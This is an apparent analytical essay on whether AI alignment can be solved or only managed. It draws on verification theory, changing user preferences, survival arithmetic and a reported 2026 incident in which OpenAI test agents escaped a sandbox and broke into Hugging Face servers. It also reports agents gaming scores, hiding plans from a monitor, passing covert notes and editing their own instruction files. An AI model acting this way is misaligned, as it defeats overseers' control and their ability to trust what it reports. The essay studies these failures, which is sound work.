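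In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent had about 60 hours to improve it and used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next. But the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a widely used index, so the test provides little evidence about a much larger gap.

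These results support the problem view in one important respect, because once people had turned a fault into a score, machines could reduce the fault quickly and cheaply. But mitigating a fault can fall far short of solving it. On at least one fault, the agents left about three quarters of the gap. The version of the study on Anthropic's blog has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized", from the title of the paper cited later, describes the result more accurately.

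A monitor, itself running on Opus 4.8, found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. In others, it copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the scoring itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest agents could produce convincing but mistaken evidence of safety where people can't check the work reliably.

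Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they chose faults for which tests already existed. Some of the most dangerous faults may be so rare or so new that nobody has devised a test for them. Others might appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each attempted remedy would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers suggest training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of models from those of earlier ones. Until somebody can do that, developers can set targets and measure progress only for faults that someone has already thought of, such as deception or flattery.

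## Whether there is a fixed target that can be met and checked

A score for flattery or deception is a target that someone has chosen and written down. Großmann doubts that anyone can set such a target for alignment as a whole, or confirm that a system met it if they could. These doubts need separate answers, because a developer might know exactly what it wanted but be unable to check for it, or might have an excellent test for the wrong thing.

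### Choosing what to aim at

Nobody can see an intention, so after an accident people can nearly always say they never intended it. If saying so is enough to make a system misaligned, misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted, but if transformers later contributed to a catastrophe, anyone judging by results would have to say the system had been misaligned from the start. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Großmann wants people to judge AI systems the same way, against a target they fixed beforehand.

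People who hold the problem view want a fixed target, but Großmann thinks they will struggle to set one. They first have to choose what the AI should serve, such as a person's instructions or their interests. These conflict when a smoker who is trying to quit asks an assistant to order cigarettes. Even narrow targets need judgement. Researchers who wanted to remove sexist associations from a program's vocabulary broke the link between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. Großmann takes this as evidence that targets are contested, but it also shows that people can settle some of them, since few would want to reverse either decision.

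*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* treats alignment mathematically, as reaching approximate agreement on a list of objectives. Once there are enough objectives or enough parties, no amount of computing power removes the overhead of reaching agreement. The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people must shorten the list or rank what is on it. It also gives procedures that do reach agreement, which are promising when the list is short.

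Großmann adds that the right action can depend on facts nobody knows yet. An AI might help a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone can tell. If a new pathogen turned out to rely on a similar interaction, the same help could become dangerous. But human chemists face this uncertainty too, and under Großmann's own comparison with negligence law, a chemist would not be at fault for failing to anticipate a pathogen that nobody had discovered.

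A model may become a flatterer if its developer tries to avoid these choices by giving users whatever they like. OpenAI came close to doing this by accident with an update to its model GPT-4o, an update it later withdrew. According to *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, positive feedback from users had helped cause the flattery, and many users still rated the model highly.

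### When the system changes what people want

The case of the assistant with a billion users raised a deeper difficulty, that an AI can change the standard by which people judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. In this model, each action can change the person's state of mind as well as the rest of the world. The state of mind, written $\theta$, includes tastes, beliefs and moods, and $R_\theta$ is the score that someone in that state would give to an action and its result.

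Over $H$ steps, the state of mind goes from $\theta_0$ at the start to $\theta_H$ at the end. The same series of actions then has several possible total scores, including

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}}_{\text{by tastes at the time}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}}_{\text{by original tastes}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}}_{\text{by final tastes}}.$$

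Suppose Dana reads the news through an AI assistant for two evenings. Each evening, the assistant either leaves her feed alone or promotes angry posts. At first, she would give an ordinary feed 6 points and an angry one 2. A single evening of angry posts permanently changes her taste, so that she would give an angry feed 12 points and an ordinary one 1.

| What the assistant does on both evenings | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By final tastes |
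|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feed alone | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Promotes angry posts | 2 + 12 = 14 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

An assistant that maximises the scores Dana gives at the time will promote angry posts on both evenings, losing 4 points on the first and gaining 6 on the second. It can do this without lying to or disobeying her. At the end she will say that she has never enjoyed the news so much, even though the assistant has served her badly by the tastes she started with.

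Carroll and colleagues prove that this holds generally in simple cases where a person can change once and can't change back. If the change makes the person easier to please on average, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause it. They think recommender systems trained on clicks roughly maximise the scores people give at the time. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to maximising the final scores, which strengthens the incentive to win people over.

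An assistant that planned only for the current evening would leave Dana's feed alone, since 6 is more than 2. But short-sighted systems exploit people in other ways. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, and a system that never looks ahead won't account for that loss. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly to avoid this.

Dana's original tastes give the sensible answer here, but a person's original tastes don't always. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he lived it. An assistant that kept following his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he wanted to stop. If someone already believed in conspiracy theories when the assistant learned their tastes, it would steer them back to those theories whenever they began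 to have doubts.

No formula can distinguish good influence from bad using the scores alone. If the assistant offers Dana piano practice instead of angry posts, every number in the table can stay the same. She dislikes the first session and loves the second, and most people would want the assistant to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and find that each either rewards objectionable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. The most careful definition allows the AI to do only what every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI, which rules out the piano practice as well as the angry posts.

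This is the best support for Großmann's claim about the target, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences perfectly and the problem remains, so more data about what people want would not remove it. But their result concerns the best possible behaviour, and they are cautiously optimistic about acceptable behaviour. People manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should count. A developer could similarly forbid some kinds of influence, such as lying or hiding important facts, without deciding what Dana ought to enjoy. Those rules wouldn't have protected her from the angry posts, which may all have been true.

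### What the impossibility results prove

Suppose that people do agree on a target and want to check whether a system meets it. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, lists three properties that they would like a checker to have:

- It is sound if it never passes a misaligned system.
- It is complete if it passes every aligned system, with a certificate that covers every possible input.
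- It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

A checker can have any two of these properties. For instance, one that passes everything is complete and quick, though worthless. Agarwal argues that no checker can have all three.

One obstacle to checking a neural network is the amount of computation it can require. In the simplest common kind of network, each unit either passes a signal on or blocks it. A network with 300 such units has as many as $2^{300}$ combinations of passing and blocking units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good checkers can skip most of these combinations, but no checker is quick for every network if P ≠ NP, a conjecture most computer scientists believe.

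Computer programs in general are even harder to check. An assistant might start a long calculation and be set to delete its user's files if the calculation ever finishes. A checker can't tell whether the assistant is safe without knowing whether the calculation finishes, and no single method can determine that for every program. Such questions are called undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Agarwal adds that today's language models have limited memory and precision, so strictly speaking the result doesn't apply to them, and the only problem is that checking is slow.

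The other obstacle is evidence, which Agarwal illustrates with a machine that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above a hidden threshold. The machine counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, because both machines answer "yes" every time. A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a misaligned machine, must therefore reject both. For any set of $n$ tests, some alignment cutoff makes a sound checker reject aligned machines over a range of thresholds at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide. This minimum width is 0.05 for nine tests and 0.0005 for 999.

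But a single test at 0.05 would separate these two machines. The result holds because the threshold can fall wherever the tests are least useful. It also assumes that the checker learns about the machine only from its answers, and an engineer who could read the threshold in the machine's settings wouldn't need any tests. With a large AI model, nobody knows in advance where the dangerous inputs are or how to read the important settings, so Agarwal's worst case is a fair warning. It reflects what people don't yet know about these models, and they may learn some of it.

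Agarwal also tried a sound, quick checker on a tiny network whose output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The checker calculates the range of possible outputs for a whole block of inputs at once, and this range becomes too wide to be useful as the block grows. It could certify blocks covering up to 49 per cent of the region. But the network was right at only 95 per cent of the points on a test grid, so the checker may have been right not to certify the whole region. Its failure to certify the rest is therefore weaker evidence of the checker's limits than it seems.

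People may still be able to prove a particular system safe. Programmers prove that individual sorting programs work, although Rice's theorem implies that no method can settle the matter for every program. They succeed because they can choose to write a program that is easy to analyse. AI developers likewise don't need a checker that recognises every aligned system. A government that rejected a hundred safe designs and approved one would still have a safe design. It would be much worse off if the certificate for that design covered only half the situations in which people would use it. Agarwal's notion of completeness requires both that the checker recognise every aligned system and that the certificate cover every situation, but only giving up the second requirement would do serious harm.

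Some writers make stronger claims. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes its five lines of argument as "an airtight case" that alignment is impossible, even for people who would tolerate a small error rate. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the conflict between soundness, completeness and tractability to systems that can handle only a limited range of inputs. Still, proving that no checker can work for every system does little to show that none can work for a system designed to be checked. Großmann accepts that worst-case results leave open whether restricted systems can be checked, and Agarwal recommends "structured risk management" with an exact statement of what each guarantee covers.

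In practice, the lack of anything precise to prove may be a bigger obstacle than the theorems. A mathematician can define a sorted list in one line, but deception in ordinary conversation is far harder to define. Today's most capable models are also large networks that developers trained for performance without making them easy to analyse.

Some targets can't be met by any system. Großmann gives the example of a model that must build a secure chat program without helping anyone to attack software. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library and avoids it with an unusual workaround. An observant attacker could then work out from the workaround where the flaw is. If a model can't distinguish honest users from dishonest ones, anything that fully helps the honest users also helps the dishonest ones. Developers then can't have both maximum helpfulness and no misuse,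 though they can check who their users are or accept a less helpful model.

### How rare failures add up

Without a proof, developers can test a system beforehand and watch it in use. Großmann thinks neither will be enough at the scale of today's AI. Suppose that a model fails once in a million uses, and people use it a hundred million times a day:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ failures a day}.$$

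Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. A hundred rude replies a day would be far less serious than a hundred sets of working instructions for making a dangerous virus. Suppose each failure would be a catastrophe, and people will accept at most a 4 per cent chance of one in a year. The model would then have to fail less than about once in a trillion uses. To be 95 per cent confident of this from testing alone, the developer would need about three trillion tests without a failure, which would take 82 years at a hundred million tests a day.

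That calculation is too simple because it treats each use as independent. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly. Großmann also mentions that an AI that copied itself could spread a fault to many systems, and that competition might favour versions that perform well because they ignore their safeguards. But a developer doesn't have to rely on counting failures if they can see how a model works, or if they keep it away from anything it could use to cause a catastrophe.

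*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sensibly draws on Popper to argue that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture and do their best to refute it. A model that scores 99.9 per cent on a benchmark has still failed in 0.1 per cent of cases, and those cases are more informative than the score. The model may be fine if they are all misspelt names, but the score is not reassuring if in each case somebody persuaded the model to disable its own monitoring.

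Monitoring catches some failures that testing misses, but it also has limits. Großmann cites a proof that, for some models, harmful requests can be disguised so that no efficient filter can distinguish them from harmless ones. The researchers constructed those models for the proof, so it doesn't show that filters for existing models must fail. He also cites an experiment that is more worrying in practice, in which monitors became less reliable when AI agents knew they were being observed.

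### Systems that are built to keep changing

These tests and proofs describe a system at the time somebody checked it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-ended AI agents need dedicated safety research before people deploy them widely, because such agents keep producing novel results after any check. The paper defines open-endedness in nearly the same way as Hughes and colleagues, so that some later result will always be harder for today's observer to predict.

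They write $h(X)$ for the harm that a result $X$ would do and $M_t$ for what an observer has learned by time $t$. The risk that the observer estimates is $\mathbb{E}[h(X) \mid M_t]$, and a result is acceptably safe if this is no more than some limit $\epsilon$. A certificate fails over time if a result soon after the check is within the limit and a later one is not:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(X_{t'}) \mid M_t] \le \epsilon \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}[h(X_{t^*}) \mid M_t] > \epsilon, \qquad t < t' < t^*.$$

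Strictly, the formula covers only later dangers that the observer could already estimate at the time of the check. It doesn't cover a result that looked safe then but turned out to be dangerous, which would be worse. Novelty also doesn't imply danger, since a program could write increasingly strange songs for a century without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues recognise that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment.

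To illustrate the risk, they cite reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their accounts. One user told it to ask before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, it condensed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. It then began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its behaviour. Its user noticed two weeks later. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but in both cases a check on the first day would have missed the fault.

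Open-ended systems make the target harder to choose as well. They have no fixed goal that people could compare with their own wishes, so their makers' values shape them only indirectly, through whatever the process rewards. Sheth and colleagues compare this with natural selection, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and also expect a large number of new results to change what people value, which would repeat Dana's problem on a much larger scale.

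They suggest limiting how much each result may differ from the last, keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, and repeating safety tests as the system changes. Each of these measures has drawbacks. They argue that nobody can maximise safety, speed and novelty together, though they support this with examples rather than a proof. They would allow more freedom in games and art than in drug discovery or robotics.

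Sheth and colleagues therefore want safety work before release and repeated checks afterwards, much as many countries test cars before sale and inspect them regularly. Inspections work for cars because cars change slowly between them, but they would be useless for an AI system that rewrote itself every night. A developer who wants a certificate to stay valid can forbid a system to rewrite itself, but would lose some of the novelty that made the system attractive.

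### Asking for less than a final answer

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people's values differ, and propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That move is still useful, because people who strongly disagree about taxes can accept the result of an election and hold another one when they change their minds. A process can also have definite requirements, such as letting the people it affects speak and appeal. Its weakness is the one Carroll and colleagues identified, since an assistant that shaped what a billion people wanted before they voted would have influenced the result even if the votes were counted fairly.

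David Dalrymple and others proposed a different approach, called guaranteed safe AI, in 2024. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the AI will meet the specification if the model is right. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin and food. The specification would set a minimum blood sugar level, and the verifier would put an upper limit on the probability that the patient's level falls below it.

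Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model, and that an accurate model is hard to get in an open and changing world. The pump's guarantee would mean little if the patient took up long-distance running and the model ignored exercise. If a verifier proves a risk of less than one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, that 1 per cent matters far more than the proof. The approach is most promising where people understand the surroundings well and can keep the AI inside them, and much less so for an assistant that talks to anyone about any subject.

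The essay on category mistakes argues that looking for a solution to alignment is misguided. It compares alignment to bringing up children, staying married and keeping peace between countries, none of which anybody solves. Couples who stay happy keep adjusting to each other as they both change. This is a good description of how people might live with AI for a long time, but even a marriage has some definite conditions that are either met or not, such as that neither spouse is poisoning the other.

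One commenter asks why a system that was generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating wouldn't count as a solution. It would at least be a definite target, because people could specify what it had to be able to do. But the commenter adds that it would have to win against rival systems and against people who opposed it, and many would see such a system as the danger they wanted to avoid. It would also have to be trustworthy before anyone handed it the job, so people would need to solve a large part of the problem first.

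*Non-termination*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against heavily AI-written work, replies that calling endless maintenance a solution encourages complacency. It predicts that alignment methods will need constant revision, that human oversight will gradually become a formality, and that nobody will ever feel that the problem is solved. A method that kept working without adaptation would count against this view. But any field that hasn't yet solved its main problem keeps revising its methods, so the first prediction would come true for now even if a solution existed. The prediction about oversight is more useful because researchers could measure how often human reviewers still overrule the systems they supervise.

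Carlsmith's condition is that people keep control and can safely get the main benefits. Most of these arguments don't apply to it, because it doesn't require a complete list of human values, a checker for every possible system or a permanent guarantee.

Checking would still be difficult. Before relying on a superintelligent agent, people would need good evidence that it wouldn't seek power when it had a real opportunity, and they can't safely give it that opportunity as a test. Artificial tests may mislead them. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models further on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model can score better because it recognises a test.

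## Whether mistakes with advanced AI can be corrected

No matter how many artificial tests an AI system passes, people eventually have to use it for real, and some of those uses will go wrong. Popper's piecemeal reformer can accept this because each mistake is small enough to correct. The method fails if a mistake is irrecoverable, meaning the people affected can no longer correct course. Whether people can learn to live with advanced AI by trial and error therefore depends on how likely such a mistake is in each trial, and on whether it becomes more likely as the systems improve.

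### Surviving a long run of trials

Only some uses of AI count as trials in this sense. A chatbot that writes birthday poems can't end civilisation, but a new system that designs viruses or runs a power grid might do lasting damage. Suppose that each serious trial has the same chance $p$ of an irrecoverable mistake, and that the trials are independent. The chance of surviving $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

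If $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 100 trials is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the risk changes by a twentieth of its value from each trial to the next.

| Risk of an irrecoverable mistake | Survive 10 trials | Survive 100 trials | Survive 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
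| Always 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Starts at 1%, then falls | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 0.1%, then rises | 99% | 7% | 0% |

If the risk of making an uncorrectable mistake with advanced AI stays constant, such a mistake eventually becomes nearly certain, however small the risk is. Over the long run, whether the risk rises or falls therefore matters more than its starting level. This is awkward for the open-ended view, because a process that never ends carries the risk indefinitely. People who hold that view need the risk to keep falling, and to fall fast enough that an uncorrectable mistake never becomes nearly certain.

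Experience is a poor guide to which row of the table applies. Surviving 100 trials rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a constant risk above about 3 per cent per trial. At a 3 per cent risk, the chance of surviving the next 100 trials would be about 5 per cent. If the risk rises with capability, a good record with weaker systems is even less reassuring.

Few people give a figure per trial. If the risk in Dalrymple's estimate of a 5–8 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction were spread evenly over a hundred trials, it would come to between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent per trial. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think that the first superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In their view, nearly all the risk lies in that one trial, and surviving earlier trials is little evidence that people would survive it.

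### Why mistakes may stay correctable

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may transform the world as electricity did and still remain a tool that people control. They refuse to give a probability of an AI catastrophe. They think nobody can calculate one, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to work from.

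Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to that of the asteroid YR4 hitting the Earth. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance of an impact in 2032 at about 2 per cent. But the asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed that it wasn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk from misalignment may also be zero, and that research could help to find out whether it is.

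Suppose somebody thinks the risk of disaster in each trial is equally likely to be zero or 1 per cent. They would then have about a 68 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials. If they did survive, they should raise their probability that the risk was zero from 50 to 73 per cent. But learning this way would mean taking a 32 per cent chance of disaster, which is a good reason to do the research first.

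Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with important work only gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let a similar system make important decisions. On this view, organisations will give AI systems dangerous jobs only after those systems have worked reliably in safer ones.

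They add that inventions take a long time to change how people work. Electric generators did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

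These delays give people time to find mistakes. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that its predictions depended on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was a serious failure, but hospitals could detect it by comparing the tool's predictions with what happened to patients.

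When an AI system misbehaves, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside it. Email filters and web browsers, for example, can catch many frauds whether a person or an AI wrote them. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, new rules halted trading when prices moved too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient in this way, better able to absorb harm and recover from it.

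They acknowledge that they leave out military AI and that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophe. Some of the measures they favour, such as releasing powerful models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one did appear. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible only if the evidence for changing course arrives while they still can, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

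Their case is persuasive for harm that depends on hospitals, employers or drivers adopting a system. Much of their confidence depends on the claim that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. But slow adoption offers no protection if a system can do serious damage while its makers are still testing it.

### Why experience may come too late

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a book on neural networks, agrees that societies have mostly managed by dealing with problems as they arise. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he estimates that for every disaster like asbestos or leaded petrol, there have been thousands of inventions whose early problems people largely overcame. He expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term, and people who worry about extinction to keep looking wrong as a result.

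Some of the best examples of mistakes being corrected come from aviation. The De Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, entered service in 1952. After three Comets broke up in the air, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. Over the past fifty years, deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about fifty. Everyone can see a crash, and it costs the airline and the manufacturer a lot of money. People learn much more slowly from mistakes when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on people who never bought the product.

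Some mistakes couldn't be corrected because they would leave nobody to learn from them. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes two predictions by nuclear weapons scientists. In 1954 the designers of an American bomb test called Castle Bravo expected an explosion equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million, because one form of lithium in the bomb didn't behave as they had assumed. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such a bomb wouldn't set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life.

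The Castle Bravo error was a tragedy, but scientists could study the lithium and correct their figures. They couldn't have learned from igniting the atmosphere, so they needed a good enough answer before the first nuclear explosion. This supports the problem view's demand for success conditions, at least for trials that could be fatal. But relying on calculations is also risky, since outstanding scientists got one of these two wrong.

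Nielsen expects the danger to rise as AI becomes more capable. He thinks that deep knowledge of nature nearly always has both good and bad uses, so any AI that greatly speeds up science will also help people discover new ways to cause harm faster. He most fears a "recipe for ruin". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines this as simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group cheaply do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find one eventually under present institutions, and much sooner with superintelligence.

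Nielsen regards loss of control as one case of a wider danger. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still help a doomsday cult or a ruthless government, and developers who learn to make AI obedient also make it easier to sell, which speeds up the race to build it. He compares aligning a powerful AI to making fire-safe matches. People protect themselves from fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than by changing the matches. As of 2014, this protection cost the United States more than $300 billion a year.

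Nielsen agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that many of the most important defences lie outside the AI system, but they disagree about whether those defences can keep up with new dangers. A laboratory with superintelligent help might discover one in a week, but a fire code takes years of argument, inspection and rebuilding.

An optimist could answer that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that their descendants would each have a thousand times as much destructive power, because they wouldn't have foreseen courts or democracy. Nielsen, who raises this reply himself, thinks it would be foolish to assume that governments will again improve fast enough. He is right, but it is also hard to judge how likely his recipes for ruin are. He admits that belief in them depends heavily on expert intuition, and that people trained in physics or chemistry tend to find them more plausible than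 economists do. If people can already describe a recipe in detail, finding it doesn't take a superintelligence, so the recipes that worry him most are the hardest to give evidence for.

Nielsen combines parts of both views. He thinks a civilisation must solve the alignment problem "over and over again", because each generation of minds will face it with its successors. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This process is open-ended, but it leaves far less room for mistakes than Hayek's or Postrel's, because a single decision could end it.

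Rapid change can also make trial and error fail, even if no single mistake is fatal. Postrel's dynamists need a few general rules that rarely change, so that people know what they can rely on. A shopkeeper treats customers honestly partly because they may come back and both sides know what will happen to a cheat. If AI made new kinds of cheating possible every few months, people might never have time to learn whom to trust. Similarly, in biology, if mutations come too fast, harmful ones accumulate before selection can remove them.

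Someone who likes progress doesn't have to welcome every kind equally. Building more houses and power lines mostly gives people more of what they already understand. Cars not only sped up travel but also helped to change courtship, by letting young couples get away from their neighbours, though this took decades. Somebody could consistently want fewer obstacles to building houses and still want society to decide together whether to build minds cleverer than human ones. But nobody can reliably predict which technologies will change how people live, and few people who saw the first cars expected them to affect courtship.

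### Two states with no way out

Lantz suggests that Hanson and his critics fear the same kind of thing, although Hanson is afraid that change will stop and his critics are afraid of where it will lead. Lantz calls it a "dead-end attractor", a state that tends to draw in whatever comes near it and that nothing leaves. The critics fear extinction, or a future in which nothing worthwhile remains, while Hanson fears a world government that never loses its power and stops people from changing or from leaving the Earth.

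Lantz compares states in which nobody could correct a mistake to rocks in front of a canoe, rather than to distant shores. The comparison is useful because people can agree to avoid such states without agreeing on where they want to go, as long as they know which states to avoid.

Reducing the risk of extinction from AI can increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose that without strict controls on AI there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, so that the chance of avoiding it for a century is 37 per cent. Worldwide controls might cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent but add a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the people in charge make their power permanent. The chance of avoiding both outcomes for a century would then be 55 per cent. If the yearly chance of permanent tyranny were 1 per cent instead, the chance of avoiding both would be 33 per cent, which is worse than having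 no strict controls. Controls that actually ended after ten years would carry much less risk of permanent tyranny.

Extinction is permanent, whereas tyranny can end, because dictators die and their soldiers sometimes change sides. But AI could make tyranny more durable, because a police force of obedient machines would never change sides. Nielsen worries about both outcomes. He observes that monitoring has been important in making aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous technologies safer, but that it gives the people who do it power over everyone else. He hopes for technical methods that limit this power, such as encryption that could screen orders for synthetic DNA while protecting customers' secrets. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole monitoring system this way.

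### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how people corrected a real mistake with capable AI agents. OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another notes on a shared server, and some reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this. |
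| 26 June – 4 July | Agents in a cybersecurity test take control of the server, which eventually stops working. Staff investigate an alert on 27 June and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, blocks the weaknesses it has found and resumes testing. |
| 8–13 July | Agents find another way onto the internet. From 11 July, they break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
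| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to the attack, starts containing the agents and makes the incident public. |

The agents were trying to do well in the test and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold useful material, including solutions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

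OpenAI took 72 days from the first warning sign, and 11 days from the July escape onto the internet, to notice the activity that led it to discover the attack. By then, Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. The software developer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

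People who expect mistakes to stay correctable have some reason to be encouraged by this. The victim's defences caught what the developer had missed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. The damage was limited, and OpenAI published a detailed account that other companies can learn from. It also announced improvements to its security, monitoring, model training and incident response. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

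But the incident weakens the argument that slow adoption will keep people safe. The model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No customer had adopted it and nobody had decided to trust it with anything important, yet it reached another company's systems from inside a test.

The first attempt at correction also failed quickly. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but agents had found a new way out by 8 July. OpenAI says the agents that devised a new way to pass notes that day came from a model trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. This doesn't prove that they learned the habit during that training, but it suggests how an undetected mistake in training could affect later behaviour. The repairs after July didn't end the problem either. In September, OpenAI paused some training after another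 agent got round its internet controls.

People who hold the problem view can also point out that the warning signs were visible for weeks. Staff investigated the June alert and connected it with the agents' notes, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand what the notes meant. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Outsiders can't check the whole story, because METR and Redwood Research's 91-page review covers only 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI set those limits. They exclude the missed warnings in May and June and the six days between the end of the attack and its detection.

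Neither side can use the incident to estimate the chance of an irrecoverable mistake, because the agents don't appear to have been trying to cause one. Their goal was to pass a test, and they didn't try to stay out of OpenAI's reach afterwards. People can correct a mistake only if they find it and act before it becomes permanent. Eleven days was soon enough here, but it might not be if a system spent those days copying itself onto computers that its makers couldn't switch off.

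## Whether cultural change driven by AI stays varied and serves people

The attack on Hugging Face left records that investigators could study, but a slow change in how people argue or raise children does not, and most of the people it affects may be content with it. People who hold the open-ended view still expect culture to correct itself, because somebody will try something different and others will copy it if it works. For that to happen, people have to keep trying different things, and the practices that spread have to be good for them. Both become less certain when AI systems write, recommend and copy ideas, sometimes among themselves.

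### New moves and similar stories

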